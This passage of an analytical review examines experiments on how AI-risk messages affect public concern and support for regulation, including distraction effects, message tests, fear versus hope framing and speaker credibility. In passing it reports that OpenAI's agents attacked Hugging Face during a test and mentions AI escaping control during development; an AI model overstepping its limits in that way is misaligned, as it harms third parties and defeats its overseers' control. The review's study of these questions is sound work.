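| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines really had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so about one in 20 tests of a nonexistent effect will produce a false alarm. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data. If none of those effects existed, three or four would probably still look significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or about 97%.

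An adjusted p-value is raised to account for the number of tests. The simplest method multiplies each p-value by that number. Hoes and Gilardi must have used a method that raises p-values less, since the p-value for another of their results rose only from 0.04 to 0.25. That result was a rise of 0.31 on the ten-point scale in ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk.

Six of the seven differences in the table are positive, so if anything the warnings made people slightly more worried about present harms. But only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 is still significant after adjustment, and it is too early to say that worrying about the risks in the warnings makes people worry more about present harms.

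The fall of 0.42 is the only result that suggests distraction. Participants in Study 2 who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less if they happened, but not that they were less likely. This makes some sense, since a biased hiring tool may seem trivial to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and a difference that small shouldn't decide whether the effect is treated as real. The adjustment also favours the paper's conclusion, because it makes distraction harder to detect.

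A better reason to doubt the fall is that Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Study 3 found a rise of 0.11, which was not significant even before adjustment. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so a fall of nearly 0.2 remains plausible but one of 0.4 is unlikely. The studies also differed in two ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, whereas those in Study 3 rated all the statements. Warnings might distract people from present harms in Britain and not in the United States, though chance is at least as likely to explain the different results.

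Participants were more worried about present harms than about existential risks, both before and after reading the warnings. They thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising because existential risks include human extinction. Some participants may have given existential risks a lower impact rating because they doubted that such a catastrophe would happen.

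*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog commentary, concludes from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because participants can rate every danger a ten, while parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space on their front pages. Studies 1 and 2 also asked participants to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but the published article bases its conclusion on the ratings. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

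So the experiments are good evidence that readers who learn about extinction risk don't stop caring about bias. But they didn't test whether an editor who commissions a story about superintelligence drops one about wrongful arrests. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists make this complaint and blame reporters as well as technology leaders. The evidence on money is slightly reassuring. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years. One funder is weak evidence, though, and the grant might have been larger without the competition.

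### Articles, videos and a live event

Most people who worry about superintelligence got the idea from something longer than a headline. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to make existential risks better known, tested the effect of news articles and videos on 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Each of ten groups of 50 saw one item and answered the same questions before and after it. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

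The Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items. The average estimate rose most, by 11 percentage points, after a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut down AI development altogether. Another *Time* article, co-written by Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, produced one of the smallest rises, about four points. The group therefore at least published a result unfavorable to its own work. Participants' concern, which they rated from 0 to 10, rose by 1.5 points after items from *The Economist* and CNN, and by 0.7 after a Fox News video.

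Neither study had a control group. Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, because they were guessing the first time or have had a few minutes to think. Others infer from the video about extinction they have just watched which answer the researchers hope for. The Observatory cannot separate these effects from persuasion, and a rise of nearly seven points in ten minutes probably includes some of each.

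Its other main measure has the further problem of treating a fall in awareness as no change. The Observatory asked participants to list the events most likely to cause human extinction, and counted someone as more aware if AI appeared on their list for the first time or moved up it. By this measure, an average of 40% of participants in the first study became more aware. But suppose 100 people answer twice with nothing in between, and 20 move AI up while 20 move it down. 20% of them would be counted as more aware, even though there was no overall change.

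The evidence comparing individual items is weaker still. In the first study, videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, a statistically significant difference. But the videos and articles had different speakers and made different arguments, so the medium may not be the reason. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on presenting international relations scenarios, compared an AI-generated video with written versions. The researchers expected the video to stir the strongest feelings, but it did not. In the Observatory's second study, the more trusted outlets generally had larger effects, but the Fox News video raised estimates of extinction risk by about eight points, as much as *The Economist* did. Each group had 50 people, so a few unusual answers can change the ranking.

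For *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. Participants then rated existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. The share choosing 1 was a third as large among readers of the frightening article as in the control group. The hopeful article raised perceived risk least, and participants found the frightening one less credible.

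She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and her dissertation was unpublished when she described it. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles may explain part of the gap. Even so, her comparison with people who read nothing is better evidence than a before-and-after study can provide, and it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi that a warning can raise concern about existential risk. So do the 97 readers whose views shifted after Hou and colleagues gave them articles about catastrophe. (Johanna also asked about regulation, where the hopeful article did at least as well.)

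*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a full-length presentation. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

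About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from about 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because participants chose from broad bands and a few people changing their answers can move the median to the next band. Most participants (61%) gave the same answer both times. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

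The people who knew least moved most:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people, but a larger study also found that experts' views are hard to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts who read texts about AI safety, including one by Stuart Russell, became slightly more concerned on average, but by too little to rule out chance. People who already know an argument may have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again. If so, a video on a general science channel should change more minds per viewer than the same video on a channel about AI risk, whose subscribers already know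 the argument.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and many already put the risk at around 50%. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher answered 5% to a similar question that did not ask respondents to assume that companies went unimpeded. Half the audience did not complete both of the study's surveys, and people whom Soares annoyed may have been more likely to leave early. There was no control group. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study.

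### One victim or many

Researchers who study charitable giving have found that people often respond more strongly to one person in trouble than to a statistic about thousands. An honours student and her colleagues tested whether the same is true of AI risks. They wrote short stories about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, with two versions for each danger, one about a single victim and one with figures for the scale of the problem. In the study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story and said how concerned they were before and after.

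Every story raised concern, and the stories about one victim raised it significantly more. Because the two versions covered the same danger, this comparison is more reliable than the Observatory's comparison of a CNN clip with a newspaper article. Everybody read a story, so we can't tell how much concern would have risen without one.

Participants also rated the stories about one victim as more vivid, and the researchers concluded from a statistical analysis that vividness explained the difference. That conclusion is less certain because the researchers controlled only which story each participant read, not how vivid it seemed. Participants who were already more worried may have found their story more vivid for that reason.

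This ought to favour people who campaign on present harms, because extinction has no victims yet, while a man arrested because software mistook his face for someone else's can give interviews. But the most compelling story in the experiment was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI system had designed, and it was the only story not taken from a news report. An invented victim may therefore be as compelling as a real one, which helps explain why Drew Spartz's video about the fictional Kyle found such a large audience. The researchers took no position on whether making people more worried is good.

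### Whether the worry lasts

In all these studies, participants answered the questions in the same session, usually minutes after they finished reading or watching. The Observatory wrote that, according to earlier research, about half of such effects tend to persist, but it did not survey its own participants again. If half the rise in its first study lasted, the average estimate would have settled at around 17%.

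Research on other subjects makes it plausible that some of a warning's effect lasts. In 2018 Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported that newspaper opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point policy scale, and that some effect remained a month later. The pieces had very little effect on readers' views about other issues, which fits what Hoes and Gilardi found about distraction. But they argued for specific policies, whereas a warning about extinction is mostly meant to change how people feel about the future. That feeling may fade faster once people return to everyday concerns.

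The effect could also grow, because someone who subscribes to Species or AI in Context sees a new warning every few weeks. No experiment has followed viewers long enough to show whether repeated warnings strengthen the effect or weaken it. Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of a whole film about AI risk, although *The AI Doc* and the videos of 80,000 Hours would be easy to test on people who had not seen them.

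A follow-up would need a control group even more than the existing studies do, because opinion changes over time even without an intervention. The Existential Risk Observatory asked participants to list possible causes of extinction before it showed them anything. In December 2022, 6.9% included AI, and in April 2023, 12.3% did. (The Observatory called this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.) Some of the difference may be because only the first group included Dutch people. But the news may well account for more of it, since ChatGPT had come out only on 30 November and the pause letter followed in March.

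## Which messages raise support for regulation?

Campaigners for AI laws need messages that raise support for a policy as well as concern about AI. Some now advise each other to talk about jobs and children and say little about extinction.

### Eighteen messages

The main evidence for that advice is a message test that Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential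 risk came last.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to make the public care about AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They had a stake in the result, because they argue from polls and psychology that warnings about extinction do not mobilise people, and they present the test as confirmation. But they think extinction is a real danger and want rules that would reduce it.

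The survey tested 18 messages using maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Forcing people to choose avoids a common problem with ratings, where people can call every message convincing.

Between them, the 1,063 respondents answered 15,945 questions. At four messages a question, that makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message. The simplest score is the number of times people picked a message as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of showings. The picks in this table are invented:

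| Message | Showings | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,540 | 1,240 | 640 | +0.17 |
| B | 3,540 | 885 | 885 | 0 |
| C | 3,540 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| D | 3,540 | 600 | 1,200 | −0.17 |

People pick Message B as best and as worst about as often as they would if they chose at random. Message C has the same score, but people feel much more strongly about it, so a campaign might use it with an audience that favors it. Two of the real messages about mental health averaged about zero because people picked them as best and as worst almost equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that such messages could work for some groups.

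### What the ranking leaves out

People pick one best message and one worst in every question, so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. A message could therefore score below zero even if it persuaded everyone who read it, or come first even if it persuaded nobody. The low score for existential risk shows that people found those messages less compelling than the ones about jobs, but it doesn't show whether they persuaded anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues still conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public.

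Like many message tests, this one had no comparison group. It did not measure respondents' support for a particular law before and after reading, or give them a real petition to sign. People are also poor judges of what persuades. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined 151 pairs of messages that had data on both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message people thought was more persuasive actually was in 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

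The same problem may affect messages about AI. One of the least popular messages in the test was a one-sentence story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It considerably lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that storytelling does worse than a plain statement of a risk. But *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about one victim raised concern more than statistics did. The texts were different, so the two results may not conflict. Still, a campaigner who relied only on the ranking might reject stories that work.

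The therapist message also shows how much one sentence can matter when each theme has only three. Existential risk might have done better with three other sentences, though Trippenbach and colleagues report that the theme generally mattered more than how they presented it. In their abstract, they overstate how uniform the result was by saying that existential risk did worst across all demographics. In their detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

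Present harms did not consistently rank above future ones. Inequality and mental health are present harms, and both did badly. Weapons of mass destruction did fairly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and an AI-designed weapon could kill millions. So people may be willing to hear about a catastrophe if they can picture how it would happen.

The winning theme, jobs, also has a weakness. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely thought of the threat to their own as a political matter and often saw retraining as their responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore win a MaxDiff test but lead people to retrain rather than get involved in politics.

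### Fear and hope

Johanna Roniger, the Oxford student whose frightening article raised perceived risk most, asked her 1,200 American participants whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was significantly higher among people who had read any of her three articles than among a control group who had read nothing. The hopeful article, which described promising work on reducing the risks, raised support most, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance.

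It does give a reason to think that warnings about extreme risk can win support for regulation. All three articles, including the hopeful one, warned that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or because people lost control of them. The second half of the hopeful article's argument was more encouraging. A message about extreme risk can raise support compared with no message, even if it ranks last against messages about jobs and children.

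Roniger's analysis suggests why hope did at least as well as fear. Participants who felt more afraid were more likely to support the agency. But those who read the hopeful article found it more credible and thought regulation was more likely to work, which seems to have made up for their lower fear. This part of her analysis is less certain, since people who already trusted regulators may have both believed that the agency would work and supported it.

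A survey analysis, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Ideology seemed to affect support for legal regulation mostly through people's judgements of whether policy was adequate. Among people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity, support was more closely tied to what they thought of the policy's content, while among people who saw it as a risk, it was more closely tied to ideology and emotion. These correlations don't show what would happen if someone's opinion of a policy changed, but they do suggest that one message will not suit everyone.

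Roniger also asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, and fear clearly raised support for it the most. Participants who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause, plausibly because someone who has just read that researchers are making progress on the risks has less reason to want one. Groups that want a regulator may therefore need different messages from groups that want a halt, such as PauseAI, and a message that builds support for one goal could reduce support for the other.

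Appeals to fear are also of limited use among Republicans, who, as Roniger noted, already saw the risk as higher but supported regulation less. An argument that a law could work without creating a huge bureaucracy might raise their support more, but she did not test one.

Both the frightening and the hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about AI risk, or start a conversation about it, within six months. Roniger did not check whether they did.

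Noah Wilson reports a more dramatic result from a pilot study. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 56% of participants said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The article used an example from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a huge company must hire an adult to run it and cannot tell the honest candidates from the schemers. This is weak evidence, because asking people whether an article has changed their minds encourages them to say yes. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary readers dismiss such arguments, but it does not establish that over half of a real audience would become more supportive of regulation.

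### Pandora's box and the electricity bill

Researchers were comparing hopeful and alarming descriptions of AI well before ChatGPT. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI in March 2020. Some participants also read that some people think AI can make people safer and improve lives (the "social progress" message). Others read that some think AI "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" message). Another group read both messages, and a control group read neither.

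Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. On a scale from 0 to 4, where higher means more support for AI, the average was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 after no sentence and 2.41 after the alarming one. The hopeful and alarming groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Pictures of Siri or the Terminator made no difference by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the alarming sentence came with pictures of killer robots from films. An earlier experiment by Obozintsev used the same two frames with university students and found no discernible effect on their opinions about AI.

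These results are weak evidence about support for regulation, since a person can want AI developed and also want rules for it. They also show only the effect of a single sentence, read in the first weeks of the pandemic by people who had probably given AI little thought. Reading a whole article has more effect. In May 2024, American researchers gave some of their 3,165 participants an article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its dangers, covering subjects such as jobs, health care and surveillance. Those who read about the dangers rated federal regulation as more important, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. The optimistic article did not reduce support for regulation.

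Even that small effect may be an overestimate. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, while the other two had 829 and 877. If the people who stayed to read were more conscientious, they may also have been more supportive of regulation to begin with.

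Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, narrowed the subject to energy and pollution. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it uses as much as whole countries do, or to read nothing. Answers ran from −100 to 100. These are the differences from the group that read nothing:

| What participants were asked about | After the positive text | After the negative text |
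|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The negative text changed people's beliefs about AI and the environment more than five times as much as it changed their support for regulation. Support rose by 5.4 points, less than 3% of the scale. This rise is statistically significant only because Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction in advance and used a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a fall. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.054. The 4.2-point fall in support after the positive text was not significant even on a one-sided test, although Brodeur and colleagues present it as a finding in their abstract.

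Support for regulation may have had little room to rise. The group that read nothing already averaged about 42, well on the side of more regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, also found strong support. Participants rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 to 7, and no message can raise the rating of someone who has already chosen 7. People can also agree with such a general statement without considering the drawbacks of regulation. Someone who strongly agrees may change her mind when she learns that a law would delay a product she likes.

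The much larger rise in support for subsidies probably has a simpler cause. The positive text was about saving energy in buildings, and the subsidies were for technology that does that. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this explanation. If they are right, a message most increases support for policies that directly address its subject, and worry about one problem is less likely to produce laws about another.

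Environmental messages have a practical advantage because they concern data centres, which people can see and local councils can refuse. Councils can do little about superintelligence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area and 21% support them.

### A better future or a broken present?

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports the largest set of experiments on messages about AI. The institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social problems, surveyed 7,867 adults in three waves, each with a control group that read nothing. The messages were about bias and who should prevent it, and none mentioned extinction.

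In the second wave, participants read one of 12 short messages. Some said that society, or the government, had a responsibility to make AI serve the public. Others criticised companies for putting profit first, described a future in which companies had to publish their data, or did both. Still others appealed to fairness, rights or justice. Participants then rated policies such as letting citizens sue over harmful AI products, requiring annual checks for bias and creating a federal commission to regulate AI. The questionnaires also covered efficacy, including whether participants thought the government could reduce bias.

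The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI openly so that it reduces bias and serves the public. In August 2026 it turned this advice into a guide for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, meant to help groups working on schools, housing, health and labour talk about AI in the same way. The advice not to call harm inevitable fits Roniger's results, since people who think nothing can prevent harm will find it hard to believe that a law will work.

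But the experiments are weaker support for the advice than their size suggests. The researchers compared each message with the control group on every set of questions, using the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The second wave alone had 12 messages and at least five sets of questions, which makes at least 60 comparisons. About three would look significant by chance even if no message had any effect. When the researchers looked for wider patterns, they also considered "marginal" results, with p-values up to 0.10.

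The fieldwork was old by the time it appeared. The institute dates it from July 2022 to March 2023, so it began before anyone had used ChatGPT. (Those dates may contain a mistake, because the institute also says that it used group discussions to refine messages for the experiments, and it dates the discussions to August 2023.)

A more basic problem is that this advice is hard to combine with a warning about superintelligence. In a pilot survey of 250 people, the institute found that defining AI as a computer process for spotting patterns in data improved people's understanding of it. The two most effective definitions also made people think less about AI as a conscious being. In its questionnaire, the institute classed the belief that AI can think and reason like a human as a misconception. Correcting that belief was sensible in 2022, and it keeps attention on the people who build and use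 AI. But a listener who has learned that AI only finds patterns in data has a reason to dismiss Hinton. Groups that campaign on bias and groups that campaign on extinction may support some of the same laws, but the simplest explanation of AI for the first group weakens the second group's case.

### Why did extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues think human psychology works against warnings about extinction because people avoid thinking about death, have a poor feel for exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

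The argument about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of their own mortality defend themselves by clinging to what they already believe. If so, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would attract attention but soon be dismissed. The supporting evidence comes from other subjects, such as advertising and conversations about cancer, and the theory itself is in some doubt. In 2022, 21 laboratories working together reported that they could not reproduce one of its best-known results.

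The ranking does not fit this explanation well either. Messages about children did very well, and people in the focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose families blame chatbots for their suicides. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind. Perhaps people can bear to think about other people's deaths but not their own. But in several experiments, including Roniger's and those of Hoes and Gilardi, readers became more concerned after reading about existential risk, though the theory suggests many would resist.

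Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length grows exponentially, doubling every four months. After four months the system can do two-hour tasks. Someone who expects it to gain another hour every four months will predict seven-hour tasks after two years, but six doublings give 64-hour tasks. Anyone who expects linear growth will find a scenario like *AI 2027* absurdly fast.

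This could well explain why people think superintelligence is far away. It is less clear that it explains the test results, since a short message about extinction need not require any extrapolation. Messages about mass unemployment ranked first, even though they also depend on AI improving quickly.

The lack of personal reference fits the ranking best. Most people have a job or know a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. However, psychologists established the self-reference effect in studies of memory, where people remember words better after thinking about whether the words describe them, and remembering a word is very different from signing a petition. Some of the results also fit this explanation poorly. Some of the strongest responses to messages about jobs came from people aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, and people without children ranked messages about children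 second. They may have been thinking of relatives, but if that counts as personal, so does almost anything people care about.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a related difficulty for Trippenbach and colleagues, who count it among the films that mobilised the public. They defend the argument about personal reference by explaining that the film's viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. But the film's success weakens the argument about death, because its viewers had to think about death for two hours.

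The researchers recorded which messages people picked, but their data do not test these explanations. They did not measure whether respondents were avoiding thoughts of death, ask them to predict how a doubling quantity would grow, or vary how closely the same danger affected their lives. They acknowledge this, calling their use of the theories "inferential" and asking for controlled experiments.

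Simpler explanations fit just as well. Trippenbach and colleagues note that many people think extinction from AI is unlikely. A message about an unlikely event gives them little reason to call a senator. Others may think extinction is likely but see nothing they could do about it. The researchers also suggest that Americans' concern about the cost of living in October 2025 helped the messages about jobs. Levels of concern about the different risks are similar. In the researchers' survey of five countries, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They put the share who worry about losing control of AI at around 60% too.

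### What would a campaign about jobs win?

Trippenbach and colleagues still want laws that reduce the risk of extinction, but they hope to get them indirectly. A campaign about teenagers and chatbots could lead lawmakers to require safety tests before release and independent audits, establish liability for harm, and protect whistleblowers. Governments could then use the same powers against more extreme dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues cite as a precedent how the separate concerns of air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a lasting agenda called "the environment".

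Lawmakers may fix only the problem that voters complained about. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that their plan could lead to nothing more than age limits for chatbots or parental controls, which might calm the public without giving the government any new ability to oversee AI. California followed this pattern in 2024, when its governor signed the deepfake bills but not the one on catastrophic risks.

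Job loss wins the message test, but it is the theme with the weakest connection to the laws the test's authors most want. Concern about jobs is probably less likely to lead to such laws than concern about children. A voter who fears for her job may want retraining, longer notice of layoffs or a tax on automation, none of which would make a powerful system easier to control. Safety tests would not help her much, because a perfectly obedient AI system could replace her just as well as a dangerous one, and companies might adopt it faster.

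Laws to protect children from chatbots come closer to addressing the fear that superintelligence will escape during development, since they can include testing and liability. But they would normally apply only to products that the public can use, and addressing that fear requires a law that covers development. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a rule about what companies may release to teenagers would not have covered that attack.

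A limited law could still be a useful start. An agency that already employs people who can test chatbots could take on harder tests sooner than a new agency could. Companies that already face audits may also find it harder to claim that audits are impossible. These benefits depend on how lawmakers write the first law, so a campaign about children would have to insist on general inspection powers rather than settle for an age limit.

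Ranking messages by their average effect may also be the wrong guide for a movement, which needs a small number of people to do a great deal. Suppose that, out of a thousand people, a message about jobs persuades 300 to sign a petition, while a message about extinction persuades ten to give up their weekends for a year. The jobs message would rank higher, but the extinction message might produce a stronger campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that people already working on AI safety were themselves moved by warnings of mortal danger. They treat these people as unusual, but people who spend a Saturday marching are unusual too.

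A campaigner who fears extinction can truthfully say that AI threatens jobs. But if she says only that, her audience won't know why she wants the law, which is arguably dishonest and which opponents are likely to point out. She could avoid this by talking about both risks, and the experiments of Hoes and Gilardi give little reason to think that concern about one will displace concern about the other.

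The sensible choice of message depends on the law campaigners want. If they want audits and liability for products already on sale, they can talk about the harm chatbots can do to children, which is easy to understand and which those measures would address. If they want to limit the training of more powerful systems, they will eventually have to explain why training itself could be dangerous, and messages about jobs don't explain that.

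## Whose warnings are believed?

Most people cannot check an explanation of why training an AI system could be dangerous, so they judge the person giving it on what psychologists call source credibility. This combines competence (whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth) and honesty (whether the speaker is willing to tell it).

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but named different sources. They attributed one article, on whether anyone could build an atomic submarine, to either Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% of readers moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with 7% when they did not. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but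 no longer connected it with its source. A speaker's reputation may therefore matter most in the first few days.

### Competence and honesty

The head of an AI company has seen models that outsiders have not, so he seems competent to warn about them. His honesty is harder to judge. If a warning puts customers off, he is speaking against his own interest, which usually makes a speaker more believable. Elaine Walster and colleagues found in 1966 that a convicted criminal could persuade people when he argued for stronger courts, but hardly at all when he argued for weaker ones. However, a warning can also serve his interest by making his product sound powerful. He also keeps building the technology he warns about, which may suggest that he doesn't believe what he says.

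People can find a company head's warning about AI persuasive and still not trust him to manage the risk. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) tested Elon Musk's warnings about AI on American adults in spring 2026. Many found them persuasive, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Nearly three years earlier, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. According to the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to new technologies, people who trust AI companies are less inclined to support restrictions. A company head's warning might therefore increase support for rules most among people who like his company, since many of the others already want them.

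The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, who most often trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. That share was 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, so many people who share the scientists' worry do not trust them or anyone else for guidance.

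ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that AI scientists were trusted less than climate scientists and scientists in general in Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. The main reason was a widespread belief that AI research is having dangerous unintended consequences. Scientists who warn about those consequences may gain the trust of the field's critics by agreeing with them, though the surveys did not test this.

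The people most inclined to defer to scientists are also the most likely to support AI research. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) divided 2,519 adults into three groups by how much authority they gave to science. Research involving AI had the support of 75% of the group that gave science the most authority and 50% of the group that gave it the least. Similar shares of the two groups (48% and 53%) thought AI very risky for society. Part of the difference in support arises because the measure of authority includes the belief that science and technology benefit society. Still, scientists who want AI research to stop have to persuade an audience that mostly supports it.

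Popular presenters reach more people than university researchers do. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, science communicators were among the top three sources of information about AI, alongside social media and traditional news. Among the quarter of respondents who knew most about what AI can already do, they were one of the top two. But people who watch a presenter every week may not think of him as someone to consult about safety. A presenter usually knows less than a specialist, and viewers who learn that a campaign group paid for a video may also doubt his honesty. Celebrities such as the Duke of Sussex bring attention but little expertise. No published experiment seems to have given people the same AI warning from a scientist, a presenter and a celebrity.

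### Changing only the speaker

In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Tamar Mitts and Shir Raviv (2024) describe a preregistered experiment that could answer part of this question. In a representative survey of Americans, they randomly varied both the content and the source of media messages about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. They measured support for regulation through attitudes and through "quasi-behavioral" measures, which are closer to action than opinions are. They do not seem to have published the results.

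The closest experiment with results is Brodeur and colleagues' study of AI and the environment. They attributed each text either to a scientist or to a news outlet. The negative text lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from the news, on a scale from −100 to 100. The positive text raised them by 20.4 and 20.7. The negative text increased support for regulating AI companies most when it came from a scientist (7.6 points), but the difference between sources was not significant. The source made a significant difference to only one outcome, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many outcomes, this result could easily be chance.

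Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the content of a message matters much more than the messenger. They cite an earlier experiment on home heating, by Hafner and colleagues, in which varying the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness also had no effect. But the messengers in their own study weren't very different. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both groups of readers were relying on scientists, and neither speaker was selling anything. A comparison between a scientist and the head of OpenAI might produce very different results.

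The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* showed voters quotations from people including Sam Altman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV, without naming the speakers. One of the two most popular statements was that AI works against "the working man, his liberty and his worth" and serves a rich and powerful elite. Only 32% agreed with Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. The popular statement evidently did not need a famous name to win agreement, though voters might have answered differently if they had known who was speaking.

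### Why people rejected the extinction statement

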